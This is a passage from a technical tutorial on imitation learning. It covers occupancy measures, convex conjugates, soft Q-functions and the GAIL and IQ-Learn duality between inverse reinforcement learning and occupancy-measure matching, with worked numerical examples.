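# Imitation learning as a min-max problem over occupancy measures, and when a Q-function can replace the reward

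## Background: policies, occupancy measures and soft Q-functions

Imitation learning trains a program to perform a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The recordings pair each situation with the action the expert took, such as a camera frame with a steering angle or a board position with a move, and usually contain no scores. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) study a common and rather strict version of the problem, in which the learner receives no reward signal and cannot ask the expert for more demonstrations while it trains.

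One influential approach treats imitation learning as a game between two players. One player picks a reward, a numerical score for each action in each situation, that gives the expert a higher score than the learner. The other picks behaviour that scores well under that reward. Ho and Ermon's algorithm, GAIL, uses an explicit reward-like function. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) replaces the reward with a Q-function, which estimates the long-run worth of each action. Comparing the two methods requires some reinforcement learning vocabulary and a little convex optimisation.

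### Decisions over time

The standard model of a sequential task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a distribution $p_0$ over starting states, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its expected return is

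$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The sum has infinitely many terms, but it can also describe tasks that end. Nachum and Dai (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Fenchel-Rockafellar Duality*, handle these tasks by adding a zero-reward terminal state that is absorbing, meaning the agent never leaves it.

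Reinforcement learning uses a reward to search for a policy with a high return. In imitation learning, the learner has no reward and is instead given state-action pairs from an expert policy $\pi_E$. In online imitation it can also act in the environment during training and observe the results, while in offline imitation it has only the expert's state-action pairs.

### Cloning the expert, or explaining the expert

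The simplest method is behavioural cloning. It treats the demonstrations as ordinary labelled data, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels, and fits a policy by maximum likelihood:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. This requires no reward and no environment. The weakness shows up afterwards, when the policy runs. Supervised learning assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs, whereas a policy's own actions help determine which states it sees next. A cloned driver that drifts towards the kerb reaches a position the expert never occupied. It has no example to copy there, and may drift further.

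*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much a clone's mistakes can add to its total cost. Suppose the clone disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$ on the states that the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the clone's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as $T^2\epsilon$. The bound is quadratic in $T$ because the clone has $T$ chances to make its first mistake, and one mistake can raise the cost of every remaining step.

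The bound is not just slack in the analysis. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example in which a learner with error rate $\epsilon$ receives its own previous output as input, where in training it received the correct one. The expected number of mistakes is

$$\frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-2\epsilon)^t\big].$$

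With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, this comes to about 29, whereas the same learner would make one mistake on average if it always saw the correct previous output. To fix this, Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, which lets the learner act, has the expert label the resulting states, and retrains on all the data collected so far. When the expert can recover quickly from a mistake, the extra cost then grows only linearly with $T$. But DAgger needs an expert who can label new states, so a fixed set of recordings isn't enough.

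How much errors compound depends on the setting. According to literature reviewed in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the right loss function can remove the harmful dependence on the horizon in discrete problems. In continuous control, no change to the learning procedure can rule out exponential growth in error. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found strong horizon dependence in its cloning experiments, while earlier work on similar tasks had found little when the policy class could represent the expert. This comparison suggests that the dependence comes more from misspecification, meaning a policy class that does not contain the expert, than from a shortage of data. So $T^2\epsilon$ is a worst case, and a clone with enough data and a suitable model may perform well.

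Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains the expert's behaviour, then runs reinforcement learning on that reward to obtain a policy. Ho and Ermon argue that compounding error, a problem for methods that fit single decisions, is not an issue here because a reward ranks whole trajectories. Many of these algorithms require a lot of computation because they solve a reinforcement learning problem again for every candidate reward.

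Inferring a reward from behaviour is also ambiguous, however much computation is used, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some differences between rewards never change the optimal policy and are harmless, while others change it only in states that the demonstrations never reached. The second kind matters when the recovered reward is used in a new situation.

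### Occupancy measures

Behavioural cloning compares action choices one state at a time. To compare whole courses of behaviour, one needs an object that also records where those choices lead. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big[d_0(s,a) + \gamma\, d_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 d_2(s,a) + \dots\big],$$

where $d_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the entries sum to one, because $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Conventions differ here. Ho and Ermon leave the factor out, so their version counts expected discounted visits.

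An arbitrary distribution over state-action pairs need not be the occupancy measure of anything. A policy cannot spend half its time in a room with no door unless it starts there. The flow constraint makes this precise. Besides being non-negative, $\rho$ must satisfy, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{\tilde s,\tilde a} \rho(\tilde s,\tilde a)\,P(s \mid \tilde s,\tilde a).$$

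The left side is the share of time spent in $s$. On the right, the first term is the part of that share that comes from starting in $s$, and the second is the part that comes from arriving there from the previous step. In *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) read the equation as a conservation law for probability mass.

These linear equations capture occupancy measures exactly. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prove that any $\rho$ satisfying them is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy, and that the policy is

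$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}.$$

To see this, let $\rho(s)$ be the sum of $\rho(s,a)$ over actions, and define $\pi$ by the ratio above. Substituting $\rho(\tilde s)\,\pi(\tilde a \mid \tilde s)$ for $\rho(\tilde s,\tilde a)$ turns the flow constraint into a system of linear equations in the state shares $\rho(s)$ alone, with one equation per state. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the system has a single solution. The state shares that $\pi$ produces also solve the system, so they equal $\rho(s)$. Multiplying them by $\pi(a \mid s)$ shows that $\rho(s,a)$ is the occupancy measure of $\pi$.

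The ratio is undefined where $\rho(s) = 0$. Two policies that differ only in states neither ever reaches have the same occupancy measure, so the correspondence is one to one only up to behaviour in such states. Ho and Ermon's statement that each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy omits this exception. The exception is minor for the theorem but matters more in imitation, because the demonstrations contain no information about what to do in those states.

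The reason for switching from policies to occupancy measures is that the return becomes linear:

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The return is not linear in the policy, as a task with two decisions shows. In the first state the agent can advance to a second state or stop. In the second it can collect a reward of 1 or leave, and either way the task ends. A policy that advances with probability $x$ and collects with probability $y$ has a return of $\gamma xy$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy $(x,y)=(1,0)$ has a return of zero because it never collects, and $(0,1)$ has a return of zero because it never reaches the second state. The policy halfway between them, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, has a return of $0.9/4 = 0.225$. Averaging their occupancy measures instead gives the $\rho$ of a policy that advances half the time and never collects, because the second policy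 never visits the second state and so its probability of collecting there does not affect $\rho$. The return of this policy is zero, the average of the two original returns.

Averaging occupancy measures corresponds to choosing a policy at random at the start and following it throughout. Syed and colleagues used this fact to convert such a mixture into a single stationary policy with the same value. The same fact shows that the set of occupancy measures is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two members is also a member. Optimising over policies directly lacks this structure. Ross and colleagues note that their imitation objective is non-convex even when the loss in every state is convex, because the policy affects which states it visits. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) treats the minimisation of any convex function of $\rho$ as a distinct class of problems. In practice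 an agent knows the transition rule only through samples, so convexity helps more with analysis than with computation.

For calculations by hand, one state and two actions are enough. Let both actions lead back to the same state, let $\gamma = 0.9$, and let the expert pick the first action 80% of the time. The single state takes up all the time, so

$$\rho_E(s,a_1) = 0.8, \qquad \rho_E(s,a_2) = 0.2.$$

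The flow constraint is $1 = 0.1 + 0.9$, which holds for every policy because there is no other state to move to. Under the unnormalised convention, the two entries would be 8 and 2.

### Conjugates and saddle points

The convex conjugate of a function $f$ is another function,

$$f^*(y) = \max_x\,\big[xy - f(x)\big].$$

In economic terms, if $f(x)$ is the cost of making $x$ units and $y$ is the price of a unit, then $f^*(y)$ is the highest profit available at that price. With $f(x) = x^2/2$ and a price of 3, the profit $3x - x^2/2$ peaks at $x = 3$, where it equals 4.5. For a general price $y$, $f^*(y) = y^2/2$. When $x$ and $y$ are vectors, or functions on state-action pairs, the product $xy$ becomes the sum of the products of corresponding entries.

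Taking the conjugate twice returns the original function if $f$ is convex and meets mild regularity conditions. As Nachum and Dai set out, we can therefore write $f$ as a maximisation over a new variable $y$: $f(x) = \max_y\,[xy - f^*(y)]$. In imitation learning, $x$ can be the gap between two occupancy measures and $y$ a reward, so a distance between behaviours becomes a maximisation over rewards.

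Contests of this kind have a natural resting place. Let one player choose $x$ to make $L(x,y)$ small while another chooses $y$ to make it large. A saddle point is a pair $(x^\star,y^\star)$ from which neither gains by moving alone:

$$L(x^\star,y) \;\le\; L(x^\star,y^\star) \;\le\; L(x,y^\star) \quad \text{for all } x,y.$$

The function $L(x,y) = x^2 + 2xy - y^2 - 4x$ has a saddle point at $(1,1)$, where its value is $-2$ and neither player can do better by moving alone. The value rises to $-1$ if the minimising player moves to $x = 0$ or $x = 2$, and falls to $-3$ if the maximising player moves to $y = 0$ or $y = 2$.

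In general the order of play matters, because whoever moves second can respond to the first move. But when $L$ is convex in the minimiser's variable and concave in the maximiser's, and some mild conditions hold, minimising the maximum and maximising the minimum give the same value. Expected reward is linear in $\rho$ for a fixed reward and linear in the reward for a fixed $\rho$, so a game over occupancy measures meets both requirements. The same game stated over policies need not be convex for the minimiser. Even when a saddle point is guaranteed to exist, it may be hard to find. Nachum and Dai warn that objectives linear in both variables can be unstable or converge poorly.

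### Entropy and the soft Q-function

Ordinary reinforcement learning is an awkward model of an expert whose choices vary, because for any fixed reward some deterministic policy is optimal. In the two-action example, a reward that favours one action makes it optimal to choose that action every time, and a reward that favours neither makes all policies equally good, so no reward makes the 80/20 split the only optimal policy.

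The usual repair pays the agent for randomness. The causal entropy of a policy is

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\big[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\big],$$

the average unpredictability of its choices in the states it visits. "Causal" signals that each choice depends only on what the agent can know at that moment. The ordinary Shannon entropy of whole trajectories would also include randomness in the environment, and Gleave and Toyer show that maximising it biases the agent towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. With an entropy weight of 1, the agent's problem becomes

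$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[r(s,a)] + H(\pi).$$

Ho and Ermon prove that the entropy, written as a function of $\rho$, is strictly concave. Adding it to a linear reward term therefore keeps the problem concave and makes the optimal occupancy measure unique. With the entropy term, a poor move by the expert is an unlikely choice rather than a contradiction of the reward. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, shows that econometricians had reached an equivalent model from a different assumption, that an agent always takes the best action after a private random shock to the payoff of each option. If the shocks have the right distribution and scale, the two models cannot be distinguished from observed behaviour.

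The solution has a simple form in terms of two functions. The soft Q-function $Q(s,a)$ is the expected discounted return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ when each later step also earns an entropy bonus. The soft value $V(s)$ is the value of being in the state before choosing, with the current bonus included. For a fixed policy $\pi$,

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)\big], \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

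To find the best policy, fix a state and look for the action probabilities $q_a$ that maximise $\sum_a q_a Q(s,a) - \sum_a q_a \log q_a$. With a multiplier $\eta$ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to one, setting the derivative to zero gives $Q(s,a) - \log q_a - 1 - \eta = 0$. Each probability is therefore proportional to $\exp Q(s,a)$. This is the softmax policy:

$$\pi_Q(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}.$$

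Putting it back into the objective gives the value of the state as a log-sum-exp,

$$V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a).$$

The calculation is a conjugate in disguise, with the Q-values as prices and negative entropy as the cost.

Suppose the Q-values of two actions are 1 and 0. A strict maximiser would always take the first action and value the state at 1. The softmax policy takes it 73% of the time, and the soft value is $\log(e+1) \approx 1.31$. The soft value exceeds the largest Q-value by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, here $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Doubling the Q-values to 2 and 0 raises the first action's share to 88%. With the entropy weight fixed, the scale of the reward therefore affects behaviour, although it makes no difference to the optimal policy in ordinary reinforcement learning.

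Substituting the log-sum-exp value into the equation for $Q$ yields the soft Bellman equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\log\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s',a')}\Big].$$

For a bounded reward, the soft Bellman equation has exactly one bounded solution. Kang's proof shows that applying the right-hand side to two candidate Q-functions shrinks the largest gap between them to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Starting from any bounded guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly therefore converges to the solution. With $\gamma = 0.9$, fifty rounds reduce the largest error to at most about half a percent of its initial size. In continuous action spaces, the sum becomes an integral that is generally too hard to compute, so practical methods train a separate policy network to approximate the softmax.

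The soft Bellman equation normally takes a reward and produces a Q-function. It also works in reverse. Given any Q-function and the transition rule, moving one term across the equation gives

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big],$$

which is the reward that would have produced it. The same Q-function already determines the policy through the softmax. Garg and colleagues start from this pair of facts. The game between reward and policy trains two separate functions, often against each other, and its instability is a familiar complaint. If one can read an optimal policy off a Q-function, and a reward as well, does imitation need a separate reward at all?

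## Why inverse reinforcement learning amounts to matching occupancy measures

In the earliest versions of imitation learning as a min-max game, the learner never finds out the expert's true reward and does not need to know it.

### The apprenticeship game

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take highway driving as their example. A competent driver trades off speed, following distance and choice of lane, but could hardly write down the weights. Abbeel and Ng therefore assume that the unknown reward is a weighted sum $w \cdot f(s,a)$ of $k$ known features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Because the return is linear in the occupancy measure, the gap between learner and expert depends only on the average value of each feature:

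$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_E) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; w\cdot\big(\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[f]\big).$$

A learner with the expert's feature averages earns the expert's return under every choice of weights.

Their algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each round it finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, the same calculation a support vector machine performs. It then runs reinforcement learning with those weights and adds the resulting policy to the list. When the margin falls below a tolerance $\epsilon$, some random mixture of the listed policies has a return within $\epsilon$ of the expert's. The bound on the number of rounds grows with $k \log k$ and does not depend on the number of states. The final weights need not be the expert's, because the guarantee depends only on matching feature averages.

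This guarantee cuts both ways, because a learner that matches a bad expert drives badly. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, change the goal from matching the expert to doing at least as well. In their zero-sum game the apprentice picks a policy, possibly a mixture, and an adversary picks non-negative weights that sum to 1:

$$v^\star = \max_\pi \min_w \big[J_w(\pi) - J_w(\pi_E)\big].$$

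The value stays the same if the adversary moves first, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. The apprentice can then choose an optimal policy for the adversary's weights. This policy does at least as well as the expert's under those weights, so $v^\star$ cannot be negative.

The value $v^\star$ can be positive because non-negative weights encode which features are good. Syed and Schapire tested this in a small driving simulator with an expert that tried to hit cars and leave the road. The expert had 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matched that rate, while the game-playing apprentice had no collisions and stayed on the road. The advantage disappears if the feature list also contains the negative of every feature. The adversary can then penalise a deviation in either direction, so $v^\star$ is zero and the apprentice has to imitate the expert.

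Syed and colleagues later wrote the same game as a linear program over occupancy measures, which ran up to a hundred times faster in their experiments. They also describe using one feature for each state-action pair, equal to 1 on that pair and 0 elsewhere. The feature averages are then the occupancy measure itself, and a weighted sum of features can be any reward. If the weights can also be negative, the apprentice must match every entry of $\rho_E$ to guarantee that it does at least as well as the expert under every reward. Ho and Ermon start from this unrestricted game and add an entropy bonus for the policy and a penalty on the reward.

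### The duality theorem

In the notation of rewards, their objective is

$$L(\pi,r) = \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r] - H(\pi) - \psi(r).$$

The reward player increases $L$ by scoring the expert above the learner, while the policy player decreases it by earning reward and entropy. The convex penalty $\psi$ limits which rewards the reward player can choose, and it can be infinite for rewards we want to exclude.

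Inverse reinforcement learning solves the game with the reward player moving first, and returns a reward $\tilde r$ that maximises $\min_\pi L(\pi,r)$. Ordinary entropy-regularised reinforcement learning on $\tilde r$ then produces a policy $\tilde\pi$. Ho and Ermon prove that this two-stage procedure has the same result as a single minimisation in which no reward appears:

$$\tilde\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\; \psi^*(\rho_E - \rho_\pi) - H(\pi).$$

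Here $\psi^*$ is the convex conjugate of $\psi$, and it acts as a measure of distance between the two occupancy measures. (Ho and Ermon work with costs, so their formula has the difference the other way round.)

The proof begins by replacing policies with occupancy measures. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the set of all $\rho$ that satisfy the flow constraint, and write $\rho(s)$ for the share of time spent in state $s$. The objective becomes

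$$\bar L(\rho,r) = \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a) - \bar H(\rho) - \psi(r), \qquad \bar H(\rho) = -\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\log\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\rho(s)}.$$

The objective is concave in $r$ for fixed $\rho$, since the first term is linear in $r$ and $-\psi$ is concave. It is strictly convex in $\rho$ for fixed $r$ if $-\bar H$ is strictly convex.

To check that, take two occupancy measures $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ and mix them in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. The log-sum inequality states that

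$$(x_1+x_2)\log\frac{x_1+x_2}{y_1+y_2} \;\le\; x_1\log\frac{x_1}{y_1} + x_2\log\frac{x_2}{y_2},$$

with equality only if $x_1/y_1 = x_2/y_2$. Set $x_1=\lambda\rho_1(s,a)$ and $y_1=\lambda\rho_1(s)$, do the same for $\rho_2$ with $1-\lambda$, and add up over all pairs. The result is that $-\bar H$ is convex. Equality requires the two policies to choose alike in every state that both of them visit. Both begin in the same starting states, so they choose alike there and reach the same next states with the same probabilities. Repeating the argument step by step shows that $\rho_1=\rho_2$. For two different occupancy measures the inequality is therefore strict.

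The set $\mathcal{K}$ is convex, closed and bounded, so a minimax theorem applies and the players can swap places:

$$\min_{\rho\in\mathcal{K}}\max_r \bar L(\rho,r) = \max_r\min_{\rho\in\mathcal{K}} \bar L(\rho,r).$$

On the left, the reward player moves second and faces a fixed gap $\rho_E-\rho$. The most it can gain is the maximum over $r$ of $\sum(\rho_E-\rho)\,r - \psi(r)$, which is the definition of $\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho)$. The left side is therefore the single minimisation in the theorem. Call its solution $\rho_A$. On the right, the maximising reward is $\tilde r$. Now compare the two:

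$$\bar L(\rho_A,\tilde r) \;\le\; \max_r \bar L(\rho_A,r) \;=\; \min_{\rho}\bar L(\rho,\tilde r) \;\le\; \bar L(\rho_A,\tilde r).$$

The middle equality is the minimax exchange. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal and $\rho_A$ minimises $\bar L(\cdot,\tilde r)$. This minimisation is the same problem as reinforcement learning on $\tilde r$, because the other terms do not involve $\rho$. Since $\bar L(\cdot,\tilde r)$ is strictly convex, its minimiser is unique, so reinforcement learning on $\tilde r$ returns $\rho_A$.

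That last step fails without the entropy term, because no reward would then make the expert's 80/20 split the only optimal policy in the one-state task. When the term is included, the split is the only optimum if the reward for the first action is higher by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$.

Functions other than entropy also work. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that any strictly convex penalty on the policy makes the objective strictly convex in the occupancy measure, and *A Generalised Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2021) extends the minimax argument to general strictly convex regularisers. However, many rewards can lead to the same optimum. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the duality pairs each optimal occupancy measure with a class of equivalent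 rewards. Garg and colleagues note that a strongly convex $\psi$ selects one reward, but this is not necessarily the expert's own.

### What the theorem assumes

Ho and Ermon prove the result for finite state and action sets, which avoids some technical questions about compactness, although most of their experiments use continuous control tasks. The reward player can choose any function of state and action, subject only to $\psi$, and the proof assumes that a best reward exists. The proof also uses the expert's true occupancy measure, which a learner can only estimate.

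The convexity assumption matters most in practice. $\bar L$ is convex in $\rho$, and the proof lets $\rho$ range over all of $\mathcal{K}$. A neural network policy can represent only some of these occupancy measures, and the ones it can represent need not form a convex set. The objective is also generally not convex in the network's weights. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) studies a closely related exchange, between maximising a return under constraints and setting penalties for violating them. The exchange is exact over all policies, even though the problem is not convex in the policy. With a finite number of policy parameters, there can be a gap, whose size depends on how well the parameters can represent arbitrary policies. For trained networks, the theorem describes the solution sought in the two-player game but does not guarantee that gradient steps will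 reach it.

### With no penalty, rewards are prices

Suppose $\psi$ is constant, so that every reward is equally acceptable. If $\rho$ differs from $\rho_E$ on even one pair and nothing offsets the difference, the reward player can choose an enormous reward there and push the objective as high as it likes. The conjugate $\psi^*$ is therefore infinite everywhere except at a gap of zero, and the policy player faces a constrained problem:

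$$\max_{\rho\in\mathcal{K}}\ \bar H(\rho), \qquad \text{with } \rho_E-\rho=0 \text{ on every state-action pair}.$$

The objective $\bar L$ is the Lagrangian of this problem, and each reward $r(s,a)$ is the Lagrange multiplier for one constraint. A Lagrange multiplier weights the violation of a constraint in the objective, and it is set so that optimizing the objective without enforcing the constraint still satisfies it. In the one-state task, the first action's reward exceeds the second's by the $\log 4$ found above. An agent that maximizes this reward plus the entropy bonus, without any information about the expert, chooses the first action 80% of the time.

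Ho and Ermon point out that classical inverse reinforcement learning is a kind of dual ascent, which explains its computationally intensive inner loop. Each round solves the whole control problem with the dual variables (the costs assigned to state-action pairs) held fixed, then adjusts them.

Maximum causal entropy methods reach the same structure without starting from a reward. They look for the most random policy that reproduces chosen statistics of the expert, and the reward appears only when the constraints are given Lagrange multipliers. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends this derivation to large populations of interacting agents whose objective is the undiscounted long-run average reward. Without a discount factor, the standard soft Bellman operator is no longer a contraction, so the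 paper modifies the transition rule to recover that property.

An exact match would be worth a great deal. For any true reward between $-1$ and $1$,

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}(\rho_E-\rho)\,r \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\lvert\rho_E-\rho\rvert,$$

a bound that Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, use as their starting point. When the occupancy measures agree, the learner loses nothing under any reward. Bergerault and colleagues also show where this stops being enough. Matching fixes the policy only in states that the expert visits. If several players share the environment, one of them can steer the others into unvisited states, and the loss from this can grow in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$ even when the occupancy measures match exactly.

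With a finite set of demonstrations, the learner should not match the expert's estimated occupancy measure exactly. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the data, so their estimated occupancy is zero, and exact matching would prevent the learner from visiting them. For example, a learner that has seen an expert drive through a junction at 48 and 50 kilometres per hour could not drive through it at 49. Exact matching also requires infinite rewards. Every finite reward leads to a softmax policy that gives each action some probability, so giving an action zero probability takes a reward of minus infinity.

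Often no policy can satisfy the constraints, so the constrained problem has no solution. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the data contain three demonstrations. The recorded visits cannot split evenly between the two states, as the expected visits of any policy must, so the empirical frequencies violate the flow constraint.

### From penalties to distances

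A penalty on the reward softens the constraints. If large rewards are penalized or forbidden, the reward player gains only a limited amount from small mismatches, so the policy can accept less accuracy on one state-action pair in exchange for more on another. The form of the penalty determines how the policy makes this tradeoff.

Garg and colleagues write the penalty as the expert's average of $r-\phi(r)$, where $\phi$ is a concave function, together with any outright limits on the reward. The terms $\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r]$ cancel, which leaves

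$$\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho) = \max_r\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[\phi(r)] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[r].$$

So the objective applies $\phi$ to the expert's rewards and leaves the learner's rewards unchanged. When $\phi$ is smooth and no constraint on the reward binds, we can maximise $\rho_E\,\phi(r)-\rho\,r$ separately for each state-action pair, and the best reward satisfies $\phi'(r)=\rho/\rho_E$.

The last column of the table gives the best rewards for the two actions in the one-state task when the expert splits its choices 80/20 and the learner still splits its choices 50/50.

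| Penalty or limit on the reward | $\phi(x)$ | Distance $\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho)$ | Best reward against $\rho$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size at most $R$ | $x$ | $2R$ times total variation | $R\,\mathrm{sign}(\rho_E-\rho)$ | $R,\ -R$ |
| Slope at most $K$ (Lipschitz) | $x$ | $K$ times Wasserstein-1 | the function of slope at most $K$ that best separates $\rho_E$ from $\rho$ | $K/2,\ -K/2$ for actions one unit apart |
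| $c\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[r^2]$ | $x-cx^2$ | $\chi^2(\rho,\rho_E)/(4c)$ | $\frac{1}{2c}\big(1-\frac{\rho}{\rho_E}\big)$ | $0.75,\ -3$ for $c=\tfrac14$ |
| Expert average of $r-\phi(r)$ | $\log(2-e^{-x})$ | Jensen-Shannon | $\log\frac12\big(1+\frac{\rho_E}{\rho}\big)$ | $0.26,\ -0.36$ |
| Expert average of $r-\phi(r)$ | $-e^{-(x+1)}$ | Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\Vert\rho_E)$ | $-1-\log\frac{\rho}{\rho_E}$ | $-0.53,\ -1.92$ |

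Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between $\rho$ and $\rho_E$. Wasserstein-1 is the least effort needed to move the probability mass of one distribution onto the other, given a distance between state-action pairs. Jensen-Shannon here means the sum of the KL divergences from $\rho$ and from $\rho_E$ to their average, which is twice the value under the more common definition. GAIL uses this distance, with a trained classifier supplying the reward.

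In each row, the reward is higher where the expert spends more time than the learner does. The reward depends on the learner's current behaviour, so it changes during training. The sign of a reward means little by itself. In the reverse KL row, both example rewards are negative, but the first action still scores higher.

The chi-squared case needs only a little algebra. For one state-action pair, let $t=\rho/\rho_E$. The reward player maximises

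$$\rho_E\,(r-cr^2)-\rho\,r = \rho_E\big[(1-t)\,r-cr^2\big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $1-t-2cr=0$, so the best reward is

$$r=\frac{1}{2c}\Big(1-\frac{\rho}{\rho_E}\Big).$$

Putting this back into the bracket gives $\frac{(1-t)^2}{2c}-\frac{(1-t)^2}{4c}=\frac{(1-t)^2}{4c}$. Summing over all pairs,

$$\psi^*(\rho_E-\rho)=\frac{1}{4c}\sum_{s,a}\rho_E\Big(\frac{\rho}{\rho_E}-1\Big)^2=\frac{1}{4c}\,\chi^2(\rho,\rho_E).$$

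Garg and colleagues use $\alpha$ in two ways in the IQ-Learn paper, which affects how their constants compare with $c$ here. In their summary of penalties, $\psi$ is $\alpha r^2$, so $c=\alpha$ and the distance is $\chi^2/(4\alpha)$. In their appendix, $\psi$ is $r^2/(4\alpha)$, so $c=1/(4\alpha)$ and the distance is $\alpha\chi^2$. At $\alpha=1$, the first convention gives $c=1$ and the second gives $c=\tfrac14$, so the best rewards against a given learner differ by a factor of four. The two conventions agree only at $\alpha=\tfrac12$. Their list of divergences uses $c=\tfrac14$, which makes the distance equal to $\chi^2$.

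With the entropy weight fixed at 1, $c$ affects the learner's behaviour as well as the scale of the reward. In the one-state task, let $p$ be the learner's probability of taking the first action. Then $\chi^2=6.25\,(p-0.8)^2$, and the policy player minimises $6.25\,(p-0.8)^2/(4c)$ minus the entropy of $p$. For $c=\tfrac14$ the minimum is at $p\approx0.723$, below the expert's 0.8. The best rewards at this $p$ are about 0.19 and $-0.77$. Their difference of 0.96 is the log-odds of 0.723, so the softmax policy for these rewards has the same $p$, as the saddle point requires. With $c=1$ the learner takes the first action only 63% of the time, and with $c=0.01$ it comes within half a percentage point of the expert. With a penalty, inverse reinforcement learning matches occupancy measures only approximately, and the entropy bonus makes the learner more random.

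Penalties also differ in how they treat state-action pairs that the expert never visits. The average over expert data does not penalize the reward on these pairs, whatever $c$ is. Under the chi-squared and reverse KL penalties, if the learner visits such a pair at all, the best reward for it is minus infinity and the distance is infinite. On these pairs, the two penalties are therefore no better than a constant $\psi$ when expert data is finite. In practice, the network that represents the reward limits it, because the network cannot set the reward for every pair independently. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon bound the reward from below, at $-R$ and $-\log 2$ respectively.

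If the learner and expert have no state-action pairs in common, total variation is 1 and Jensen-Shannon is $2\log 2$, however far the learner is from the expert's path. Zhu and colleagues explain that a Jensen-Shannon classifier can then saturate and give almost no gradient, often early in training when the learner most needs guidance. Wasserstein-1 still reflects how far apart the two are, but it requires choosing how to measure distance between pairs. For a robot arm this might be the distance between joint positions, and a poor choice leads to poor guidance.

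In the IQ-Learn paper's only direct comparison of divergences, Garg and colleagues trained on a single demonstration of a simulated lunar landing, with ten random seeds. Jensen-Shannon, chi-squared and squared Hellinger (another distance based on density ratios) performed about equally well, and KL did worse. One easy task is not enough to show which divergence is best. KL's lack of a floor on unseen pairs cannot by itself explain its worse performance, because chi-squared also has no floor and did well.

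### Reward classes that are too small

Penalties can also be too strict. Apprenticeship learning is the case of the theorem where $\psi$ is zero for weighted sums of the chosen features, with weights inside the allowed limits, and infinite for every other reward. The distance $\psi^*$ then measures only differences that some reward in the class can express.

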